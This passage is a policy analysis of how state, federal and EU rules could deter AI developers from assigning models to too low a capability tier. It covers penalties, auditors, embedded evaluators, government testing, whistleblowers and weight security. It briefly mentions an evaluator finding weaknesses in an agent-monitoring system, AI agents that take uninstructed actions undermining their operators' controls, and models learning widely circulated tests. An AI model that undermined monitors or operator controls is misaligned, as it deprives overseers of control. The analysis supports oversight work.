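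Executives are also most exposed under securities law. Directors, and the executives who sign the registration document for a share sale, can be personally liable for false statements in it, although they can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully. The three state AI laws penalise the developer, and the FRONTIER Act's criminal provision covers wilful defiance of an emergency order, not a false tier. A manager who chooses a weak test to save a launch therefore risks little personally under the AI laws and may receive a bonus.

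A government contractor that lies to get paid can also owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act, and the government can bar it from new contracts. But Anthropic earns very little from government work, so business customers matter much more. If customers who provide 3% of a company's $50 billion annual revenue left for a year, the company would lose $1.5 billion, as much as the maximum EU fine. It is uncertain whether customers would leave over a false tier.

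### How penalties can reward vague promises

A company that must obey its own framework takes a legal risk with every specific promise in it. Suppose one company promises 100 attempts at each dangerous task, using the best available tools, and makes only 80. A rival promises "appropriate" testing and makes five. The more careful company has broken its framework and could owe $1 million, while the rival has probably not broken its own. The next version of each framework is therefore likely to be vaguer. OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex has already shown that an ambiguous phrase can help a company accused of a breach.

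A company can also avoid breaking a promise by weakening it first. California lets a developer change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming the model's tier. A company that moved as fast could weaken a requirement, release the model and explain the change almost a month later. Critics would at least have a justification to examine, which they did not always have when frameworks were voluntary.

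State laws limit vagueness a little. A California framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including thresholds, the security of model weights and the use of outside evaluators. New York's wording is stricter, requiring the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject. New York's financial regulator can also write rules to implement the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, California's law, says the right level of detail there is still an open question. Under that law, the report says, government trusts companies to design their own practices but has the means to verify their claims.

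Minimum standards would make vague promises less useful. If every company had to make at least 60 attempts per task and try several setups, a company couldn't gain an advantage by promising less. The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official set such minimums. In Europe, the Code of Practice already commits companies that sign it to state-of-the-art elicitation. Any such standard is hard to keep current. Anthropic's automated research tasks lost much of their value within months, and a rule that named them would have required companies to keep running tests that every new model passed.

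### How penalties can reward not looking

Several duties in the state laws depend on what a company has found out. A developer must summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, and every three months it must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company that does few assessments therefore has little to summarise. Its framework has to describe how it assesses models against its thresholds, so it must commit to some testing, but it can commit to very little.

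If a company never runs a test, it has no internal emails about the result that could contradict its public statement, but it would still have to show that the statement was reasonable.

Some provisions reduce this advantage. California gives a company 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York gives a company 72 hours from when it decides that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe so, so it can't delay the deadline by refusing to acknowledge the incident. Illinois has a similar rule. A comparable rule for tiers would penalise a company that had strong warning signs and chose not to investigate, as well as one that tested and lied.

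A duty to test, like the EU's, is the most direct remedy. Another is to make fines depend on how hard a company looked for problems. A company that tested thoroughly and missed a danger would pay less than one that barely tested. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) shows that such fines can give the right incentives to companies that audit their own compliance with environmental rules.

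For AI, this would require a regulator to judge how much effort a company put into testing, which is easier than judging what a model can do but still not simple. The regulator could compare the number of attempts, the tools, the staff hours and the computing power with what other developers used on similar models. Companies might respond by running many low-effort tests that look thorough, so the regulator would also have to check whether the tests could find the danger.

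### Does leniency bring confessions?

None of the three state laws guarantees a lower fine to a company that reports its own mistake. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered such reductions since 1995. Under its Audit Policy, a company that finds a violation through a systematic audit, reports it within 21 days, fixes it and meets several other conditions can avoid the entire punitive part of its fine. A company that meets the other conditions but found the violation some other way can avoid 75% of that part. The EPA can still take back whatever the company gained by breaking the rule, and the policy excludes violations that caused serious harm.

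*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compares the violations that companies reported under this policy with those that the EPA found itself. It concludes that the typical self-reported violation was relatively minor. Self-reported violations more often involved paperwork and less often involved emissions. The policy may have led companies to report violations that cost little to admit while keeping quiet about serious pollution. Companies with good auditing programmes may also have had fewer serious violations to report.

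*Coerced Confessions* (2008), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action. They were also more likely to report where they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Leniency helped, but companies also seem to have been more willing to report when they already felt watched.

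There is some evidence that regulators were right to reward companies for reporting their own violations. Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that companies that reported violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. This improvement suggests that it was reasonable for regulators to shift their attention away from these companies, as they had done. But the companies chose to take part, so those that already intended to improve may have been the most likely to report.

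A similar policy for AI would need a large fine to reduce. Suppose a company discovers that a released model belongs in a higher tier, and the necessary safeguards would cost another $300 million. With a fine of $1.5 billion and a one-in-three chance of detection, keeping quiet has an expected cost of $500 million. What confessing costs depends on how much of the fine the regulator waives:

- **No reduction:** $1.8 billion, so the company keeps quiet.
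- **A 75% reduction:** $675 million, so it still keeps quiet.
- **A full waiver:** $300 million, so it confesses.

If the company has already built most of the safeguards and needs only $20 million more, the 75% reduction in the fine is enough to make confessing cheaper than keeping quiet, because confessing costs $395 million. With California's $1 million fine, keeping quiet costs about $0.3 million on average, so the company will not spend even $20 million to correct the tier, however much of the fine the state forgives.

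A full waiver would also let a company launch in a low tier, sell the model without safeguards during its most profitable month, then confess and pay nothing. Taking back the gains, as the EPA does, would prevent this if a regulator could calculate them. For AI, the regulator would have to estimate how much the company would have sold if it had waited, and the company's lawyers could dispute that estimate for years. A short deadline for confessing would limit the gains without this calculation.

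### The case against heavier penalties

Industry groups argue that state regulation already costs too much. An economist at the Computer & Communications Industry Association estimated that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. He expects about $561 billion of that to come from extra tax revenue if businesses adopt AI faster. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, many of which have nothing to do with capability tiers, so it is little help in judging how larger fines would affect a dozen developers.

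*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the association's chief executive, Matt Schruers, also warned that inconsistent state rules fall hardest on smaller businesses. This is a good reason to be careful with laws that cover every company that uses AI, but a weaker objection to the penalties in the three state laws, which apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A fine set as a share of revenue, as in the EU, would also adjust to the company's size. The concern is stronger if legislators cover start-ups that spend heavily but earn little, because a fine large enough to deter Anthropic or OpenAI could bankrupt a start-up.

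OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law, according to the Daily Herald. They may consider its duties affordable or useful, or prefer it to stricter rules. Their support is not evidence that they would accept fines large enough to change a decision about a tier.

Heavier penalties could also make companies publish less. California encourages developers to disclose more than the minimum but doesn't require it, and a prosecutor might call any additional claim in a system card misleading. Anthropic admits many doubts about its own tests in its reports. If the company faced a possible billion-dollar fine, its lawyers might replace those admissions with a short statement that the model did not meet the threshold. A regulator could reduce this risk by protecting candid statements of uncertainty and requiring companies to hand over their full test records in confidence.

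The strongest objection is that regulators would often punish judgements on which informed people disagree. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, differed by a factor of about 24. If a company could lose 3% of its turnover for choosing the wrong estimate, it might put every model in the high tier, which would then no longer distinguish dangerous models from the rest. Officials could also use the threat of penalties against a company they disliked, as the Cato Institute fears after the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

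These objections are strongest against penalties for assigning a model to the wrong tier. They are much weaker against penalties for hiding a result, skipping a required test or destroying test records, because an investigator can establish those facts without deciding how dangerous the model is. A legislature could therefore raise the fines for such conduct to a share of turnover without punishing honest errors of judgement.

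## Who could detect a wrong tier?

The earlier examples assumed a one-in-three chance that somebody finds out when a company puts a model in too low a tier. Four groups could find out before anyone gets hurt: external evaluators, who test the model; auditors, who check the company's claims and procedures; government testers; and the company's own employees. If each group had an independent 10% chance of finding the error, at least one would find it 34% of the time. In practice, they tend to miss the same errors because the company largely controls what all of them can see.

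They are also suited to finding different errors. An employee or an auditor could come across records of an alarming result that a company hid. If the company's tests were too weak to produce an alarming result, finding the error requires somebody to test the model better than the company did.

| | Can they find a result the company hid? | Can they find an ability the company missed? | Who controls their access? |
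|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluators | Rarely, unless they see internal records | Yes, with enough time and the right version of the model | The company |
| Auditors | Yes, if they see complete records | Only if they also test the model | The company, within any legal duty to hire an auditor |
| Government testers | Rarely | Yes, especially in cybersecurity | The company, because US testing is voluntary |
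| Employees | Yes | Rarely | The company, within the limits of whistleblower law |

### External evaluators

Most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information and public products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Outsiders who test a model only after its release can't warn anyone beforehand, and the model's safeguards may hide what it can do. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute need the company's agreement to test a model before release.

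*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, evaluators send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. With grey-box access, they also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. This can reveal rare abilities, because a model that never writes the correct next step in ten attempts may still have given it a 5% chance. With white-box access, evaluators can examine everything and train the model further, for instance so that it stops refusing dangerous requests.

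Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access and minimal information might be enough for a minor update, but they suggest white-box access when a model's abilities jump sharply or its release depends on the results. A model near a capability threshold will often meet one of those conditions, yet evaluators often get only black-box access for a few days. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

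Evaluators need time because they have to build their own test setups. In an earlier example, half of all reasonable setups never brought out a dangerous ability, and the other half brought it out in 10% of attempts. Suppose an evaluator needs two working days for each setup and makes ten attempts with it. The evaluator can try two setups in one week, with a 55% chance of finding the ability, or ten setups in four weeks, with a 98% chance.

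An evaluator with less time and weaker access than the company will usually get lower scores than the company could. In December 2024, for example, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. When the research organisation Epoch AI tested the released version in April 2025, it got about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better tools, more computing power or a different selection of problems. OpenAI wanted a high score because skill at mathematics helps sell a model and doesn't raise its tier. If the test had measured a dangerous ability, OpenAI could have cited Epoch's 10% and would have had little reason to seek a higher score.

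An evaluator with better access can reach a different conclusion. METR's November estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving was higher than Anthropic's own because METR included unreleased models. An evaluator who saw only released models would probably have confirmed Anthropic's estimate.

Companies can also restrict evaluators or stop using them, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Brundage and colleagues add that developers can influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether the public sees it. An evaluator that wants to be invited back therefore has some reason not to embarrass the developer.

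### Auditors

An auditor could ask for the test logs and discover that staff made five attempts at a task when the company's framework had committed it to a hundred, or that they left the worst result out of the system card. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, so that readers know how much confidence to place in an audit.

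At AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more private information, rely less on the company's word and consider the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out important deception by the company only at AAL-4, and neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

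No audit can currently prove that a company is hiding nothing. But even at AAL-2, a company that wanted to hide a result would have to keep its story consistent across logs, messages and staff interviews, which is much harder than leaving a number out of a system card. Some contributors to the proposal work for organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo, and would gain from a larger role for outsiders. That is a reason to look carefully at who pays for audits, but it doesn't weaken the argument for deeper access.

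From 2028, Illinois will require yearly audits of whether companies comply with the law, including whether they follow their own frameworks, but the audits won't check whether each model is in the right tier. If a framework promises only "appropriate" testing, a company could pass the audit with a dangerous model in a low tier. The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill, would also require a yearly compliance audit. According to Rep. Trahan's office, a redacted version of the audit report would be made public and sent to the Commerce Department, the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general.

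### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get roughly the same access as employees to a company's systems, staff and documents, usually by working in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two such assessments. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

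In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to an ongoing arrangement whether or not others followed. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Companies can withdraw public promises like these, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause training.

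Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information from a report, but the evaluators would control the rest of the text and tell readers whether a removal affected the conclusions. These terms matter because a company may cut a report heavily, as Anthropic did with METR's November report.

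Under the proposal, the evaluators would at a minimum examine how a company monitors its AI agents, what restrictions it places on them, and whether its models behave as intended. They wouldn't have to check whether the company had assigned the right capability tier, but adding this would be fairly easy once they were on site. They could read the dated internal records that would help to tell a careful company from one that waits until it can afford the safeguards.

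### What happens when a company pays its own auditor

In Illinois, each company will choose and pay its auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a test of a similar arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Gujarat required highly polluting factories to have their emissions audited every year and the results sent to the state regulator. Each factory picked and paid its own auditor, who risked losing a customer by reporting bad news. For two years, Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 factories, which they chose at random:

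- The factory no longer chose its auditor. The experiment assigned one at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee, which was high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements. These visits were called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if the back-checks showed that their reports were accurate.

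Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in their smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit. They reported more pollution, while actual pollution fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The factories that had polluted most made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the difference came from the rules rather than from better auditors.

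Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Pollution is also easier to check than an AI model's abilities. An engineer can get the right answer by putting a probe in a chimney, but two skilled teams can honestly disagree about what a model can do. And AI evaluators may care more about their reputation or about safety than auditors who compete for routine work do.

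Even so, the experiment is a strong reason not to let a company choose its own evaluator. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which removes one source of bias. But it needs access to their models and data, and the threat of losing that access could influence an evaluator as much as losing a fee.

A central fund wouldn't cost much by the industry's standards. If a company with $50 billion in annual revenue paid 0.1% of it, that company alone would contribute $50 million a year. Assigning testers at random would be harder, because few organisations can test for biological or cyber dangers, but a regulator could draw from a short list of qualified ones. For back-checks, a second team could repeat a random sample of the tests on the same version of the model. If it found an ability the first team had missed, the regulator would learn about the quality of the first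 team's work as well as about the model.

Brundage and colleagues propose some of the same protections, including standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods when people move between AI companies and auditors. They also call for urgent work on paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. The Gujarat results suggest that such payment rules should be central to any auditing law, but Illinois has not made them so.

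### Government testers

The US government tests models through a small Commerce Department centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026, the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and it can test them in classified facilities. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated older agreements, so all five major American developers now take part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. But participation is voluntary, and the centre has no permanent legal standing.

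By November, the centre also had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Associated Press, citing two former officials, says the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If government testers find a dangerous ability and tell only the company and the White House, customers and investors never learn that the tier was wrong, and the company avoids some of the largest losses it could face.

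#### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gives the government its own category of AI model, the "covered frontier model". Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold for the category. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects secret government networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

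The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A company can ask whether a model it is developing qualifies. If the model qualifies, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the company and the government choose together. Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). If open models trail the leaders by six to nine months, 90 days would have used up a third to a half of that lead.

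The "covered" label is separate from a company's High and Critical tiers, and the order doesn't require the company to add safeguards to a covered model or change its tier. The order also applies only to hacking, so it doesn't check a company's judgement about biological weapons or AI research. It improves accuracy mainly by providing a second opinion from people who don't lose sales if the answer is unwelcome.

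But the government has its own interests. The NSA could use a model that is good at hacking, and reportedly already uses Mythos. Its deputy director wants access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. That gives the agency a reason to set its threshold low.

The company still decides whether to submit its model. The 30 days give it a reason not to, unless the government's tests can run alongside its own. But refusing may be risky. The order explicitly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, but ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department's directive took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the suspension implicitly threatened every other developer. As evidence, it cites OpenAI's restricted preview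 of GPT-5.6, which ended only after the administration approved a broad launch in July.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning advocacy group that often criticises Trump, nonetheless accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It mainly fears that a president could secretly approve a friendly company's model and block a rival's. Pressure to submit models helps detection because companies are less able to decline the government's tests, but it also means that political favour could influence the result.

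#### What a secret threshold costs

The White House said on 3 August that the voluntary framework was final, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the starting date, as Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

Secrecy has an advantage because models learn tests that circulate widely. OpenAI suspected this had happened when GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on a set of known browser flaws. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a new test of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the government centre. Scale's Max Fenkell argues that governments need tests that no model has seen. Scale profits from this view because it builds such tests, but Astra's score supports it.

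This is a stronger reason to keep the questions secret than to hide the threshold. For example, the government could announce that a model qualifies if it can break into a well-defended network without human help, and still keep the test networks secret. The full details of the threshold might show attackers which skills the government fears most, but a general description would reveal little beyond what OpenAI already publishes about its Critical tier.

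If nobody can read the threshold, a company can't predict whether its model will meet it or prepare the safeguards. Outside experts can't tell whether the threshold is too high or too low, or whether officials apply it equally to every company. They also can't compare the government's decision with the company's tier, and that comparison would be the most useful thing about having both.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points to a related weakness. The NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluation standards, while the government keeps the final decision. These centres can handle secrets and don't depend on AI companies for money. The proposal resembles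 the central payment in Gujarat, but the centres would depend on the government whose methods they were checking.

### Employees

An employee may know that a company dropped a bad result, shortened a test or challenged only the colleagues who gave worrying answers. Employees are better placed than any outsider to find a hidden result, but those who report one may lose their jobs, friends and a great deal of money.

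California's SB 53 removes some of that risk. Developers may not punish covered employees for reporting, or use contracts to stop them from reporting, a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. Employees need reasonable cause to believe the report is true, and can make it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

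The law covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester probably qualifies, but an engineer who happens to see a hidden result may not, and an outside contractor who ran the test would not. Anyone not covered would have to rely on other whistleblower laws. Since choosing the wrong tier isn't a violation in itself, an employee who believes a model belongs in the High tier also has to point to a serious danger, a false statement or a broken commitment.

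Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect more people, including former employees and contractors. It would cover reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company broke no law. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive twice their lost pay, and companies couldn't use employment agreements to waive these rights.

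Contracts have been a serious obstacle to staff speaking out. In *ChatGPT Can Talk, but OpenAI Employees Sure Can't* (2024), the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused, expecting to give up most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares and released former employees from the promise.

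Owning shares discourages testers from disclosing a false tier, even if nobody threatens them. If the disclosure cuts the company's value by 10%, a tester with $5 million of its shares loses $500,000, even if the company obeys every whistleblower law. A tester who resigns also forfeits any unvested shares.

A reward could offset this. Under the False Claims Act, the law behind the MORSECORP settlement, a successful whistleblower usually receives 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. SB 53 offers no reward, and 30% of its maximum fine would be only $300,000. A 15% share of a $600 million fine would be $90 million, which would outweigh almost any employee's losses but could also attract weak or malicious claims.

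One person speaking out can still have an effect. The Associated Press reports that Trump made a series of policy changes after a little-known Anthropic engineer resigned and warned about the dangers of AI. But the warning was about AI development in general. To show that a particular tier was wrong, an employee would usually have to disclose test results, which is legally much riskier than stating an opinion.

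### Incidents

An incident can reveal an ability that every test missed, but usually only after someone has been harmed. Hacking at least tends to leave traces in the victim's systems, as it did at Hugging Face. If a model helps someone plan a biological attack, investigators may not discover its role until long after the attack, if ever.

Near misses are more useful, because investigators can learn from them before anyone gets hurt. ExecutiveGov reports in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* that three federal agencies issued ten voluntary practices in October 2026 for incidents during training and testing. They include watching for unexpected behaviour, confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work, and notifying the government. The guidance covers AI agents that take uninstructed actions and undermine their operators' controls. It doesn't call for companies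 to report an alarmingly high score on a weapons test if the model was following instructions.

### Secrets, staff and speed

Companies have good reason to worry about what outside evaluators might learn and pass on. An evaluator who studies a model's safety filters learns how to get around them, and one who works with several developers may carry know-how from one to another, even unintentionally. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and point to protections that other industries use, such as vetting, supervised document rooms and temporary accounts with limited access. Inspectors also work on site at banks, nuclear plants and drug factories. Working on site can be safer than remote access because the company can stop evaluators from taking sensitive files away.

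A company may also keep evaluators out because it fears they will find something that leads to a lawsuit or damages its reputation. This is another form of strategic ignorance, in which the company avoids an outsider instead of a test. Clear redaction rules can protect trade secrets, but they shouldn't let a company hide embarrassing findings. A legal duty to admit evaluators would prevent it from shutting them out when it expected bad news.

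The shortage of qualified people is harder to fix. Many of those who understand the most advanced models have worked for the companies that build them. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to direct the US testing centre, but the government pushed him out after four days. White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware. Strict independence rules shrink the pool of candidates further. But few models are near a threshold at any one time, so a modest number of experts could assess them if somebody paid the experts enough and the companies had to give them access.

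Testing methods also fall behind the models. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. A test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want those conclusions to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and they want new reviews after major releases or incidents.

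Checks on a company's conduct go out of date more slowly than tests of its models, because an auditor can compare the logs with the company's promises even when experts disagree about how best to test the models.

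## Does government help with security make honesty cheaper?

Government help with security can make it cheaper for a company to admit that its model is dangerous, but it probably can't make honesty profitable by itself. The help mainly reduces the cost of protecting the model, and the delay and lost sales from a high tier are likely to cost the company more than that protection. Much of the help that would matter most has only been proposed.

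### Why a company can't reach SL5 alone

SL5 is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND (2024) concluded that nobody could yet achieve it and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares the attacker to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who can spend years and up to $1 billion on an operation. The draft standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose contributors include security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic.

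Under RAND's version of SL5, a company keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, except where it has to serve customers. It also supervises everyone with physical access, buys only from extremely reliable suppliers, and builds eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4. The draft standard adds a physical limit on how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights. If the weights take up 5 terabytes and the connection carries at most 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who controlled the whole connection would need 500 days to copy them.

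A company can isolate a network without government help, but it can't easily test its defences against a state. According to Mitch and colleagues, commercial attack teams typically spend two to three months on a target, while the US cybersecurity agency CISA once spent eight months attacking a single federal agency. Some government teams also use classified intelligence to imitate Chinese or Russian methods. Ladish (2024) adds in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that states can do things that are illegal for a hired tester, such as placing spies among a company's staff. Ladish runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI misuse, and used to work on security at Anthropic.

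Companies also struggle to find out whether an employee works for a foreign intelligence service. The draft standard sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity and has applicants fill in a private version of the government's clearance form. But a company can check the answers only against sources it may lawfully use, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt this is enough for SL5.

Hardware security takes the longest to improve because a chip designer has to add stronger protection before manufacturing begins. A company that asks for it after finding a dangerous ability in its model is years too late. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the features that keep a model's memory private depend on a separate processor, so an attacker who takes over that processor may get around them. The makers of such chips also don't promise that the chips will withstand physical attacks.

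The task force wants to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 and to let a company switch to it within six months of deciding to. The cost is very uncertain. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, but said he had no well-calibrated estimate. For a company that spends $30 billion a year, that would be $10 billion, or 20 times the cost of a high tier in the earlier examples.

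OpenAI and Anthropic are apparently well short of this. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that both were at or just below SL3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The Financial Times relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify its report.

None of the frameworks compared earlier requires SL5 for any tier, so its cost doesn't yet discourage companies from declaring a tier. But companies have little reason to write a requirement into their frameworks if they can't meet it. Government help might therefore change what companies promise before it changes which tiers they declare.

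### Is SL5 practical for a commercial product?

RAND interviewed 32 experts, who disagreed most about the highest security levels. Some thought the measures for SL3 would stop any attacker. Others thought no system could do much to hinder the best state operations. If they are right, a government could spend billions on SL5 without protecting the weights. The most controversial measures were those that would slow the company's work, such as limiting access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer.

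Selling a model makes SL5 even harder to achieve, because customers use the model over the internet. RAND didn't think a company could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with standard products and methods. It called for more research into how to serve customers at SL5.

A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without stealing the weights. In September 2026, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models through millions of ordinary interactions, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that an employee can pass on some research methods in a brief conversation, which no limit on a data connection would prevent.

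These objections weaken the case for SL5 but don't refute it. Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model and can run it without safeguards, while a company that distils a model has to train its own copy and may not reproduce every ability. SL5 is also more practical for a model that a company uses only for its own research, since no customers need access. Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a company that is close to fully automating AI research. Outsiders find it especially hard to check such a company's assessment of its internal model, so an incentive to be honest would be particularly valuable there.

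### What help is available?

The US government already offers several kinds of security help, but it designed most of them for defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. The more ambitious proposals come largely from Mitch and colleagues and from Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Nevo also led RAND's study of model weights.

| Help | Available to at least some companies | Proposed for AI companies |
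|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Public warnings for everyone, classified briefings for some large firms | A centre for sharing threats to AI, and faster clearances for staff |
| Attack testing | Free NSA tests for defence contractors, free CISA tests for some other organisations | Quarterly attacks by the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA |
| Background checks | Security clearances, usually for government work | Checks without a formal clearance, or pass/fail screening of names |
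| Standards | General cybersecurity standards, and a voluntary British code for AI | A federal standard for protecting model weights |
| Secure sites | None known to meet SL5 | Pilot sites, followed by government-owned data centres |
| Money | Income from government contracts | Tens of billions of dollars for secure data centres |

The September warning about distillation is a recent example of intelligence that every company could use, whatever tiers it had declared. But government advice can be awkward to follow. The agencies recommended that companies subtly alter a model's answers when they suspect distillation, and Anthropic had already had to apologise for a similar tactic with Fable 5.

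Companies such as Google and Microsoft also receive classified intelligence, but newer AI companies may lack the secure rooms and staff with security clearances needed to handle it. In July 2025, the Trump administration proposed a centre where AI companies and the government could share information about threats.

Government attack teams are in short supply and have trouble keeping staff. CISA's team lost people in the government cuts of early 2025. The voluntary testing programme that began in 2026 doesn't fill this gap, because it measures what a model can do, not how easily someone could steal it. DiMolfetta reports that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies take part.

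Only US citizens can get a security clearance, so requiring one would exclude many AI researchers, and the agency that does the checks has a long backlog. Simpler screening would cover more people. When the government checked the names of staff at high-risk chemical plants against its terrorism watchlist, it found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. A similar check might catch known foreign agents at an AI company, but not an employee who starts selling secrets after being hired.

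Britain helps mostly through advice and testing. Its AI Security Institute tests the safeguards of some leading models, and the government published a voluntary code of practice for the cybersecurity of AI in January 2025. A British company generally needs a government sponsor before its staff can get security clearances.

The public may not know about all the help the government offers. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the White House was developing secret safety measures with companies, an approach that lawmakers criticised as "ad-hoc". Secret help can protect a model, but it can encourage honesty only in companies that know about it.

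### How much does help change the incentive?

Suppose a high tier costs a company $500 million: $150 million for security and $350 million in delay and lost sales. If the government pays for all the security, reporting the result honestly would still cost the company $350 million. With a one-in-three chance of detection, ten violations in each of the three American states with penalties would cost a dishonest company only about $22 million on average, so it would still save money by hiding the result.

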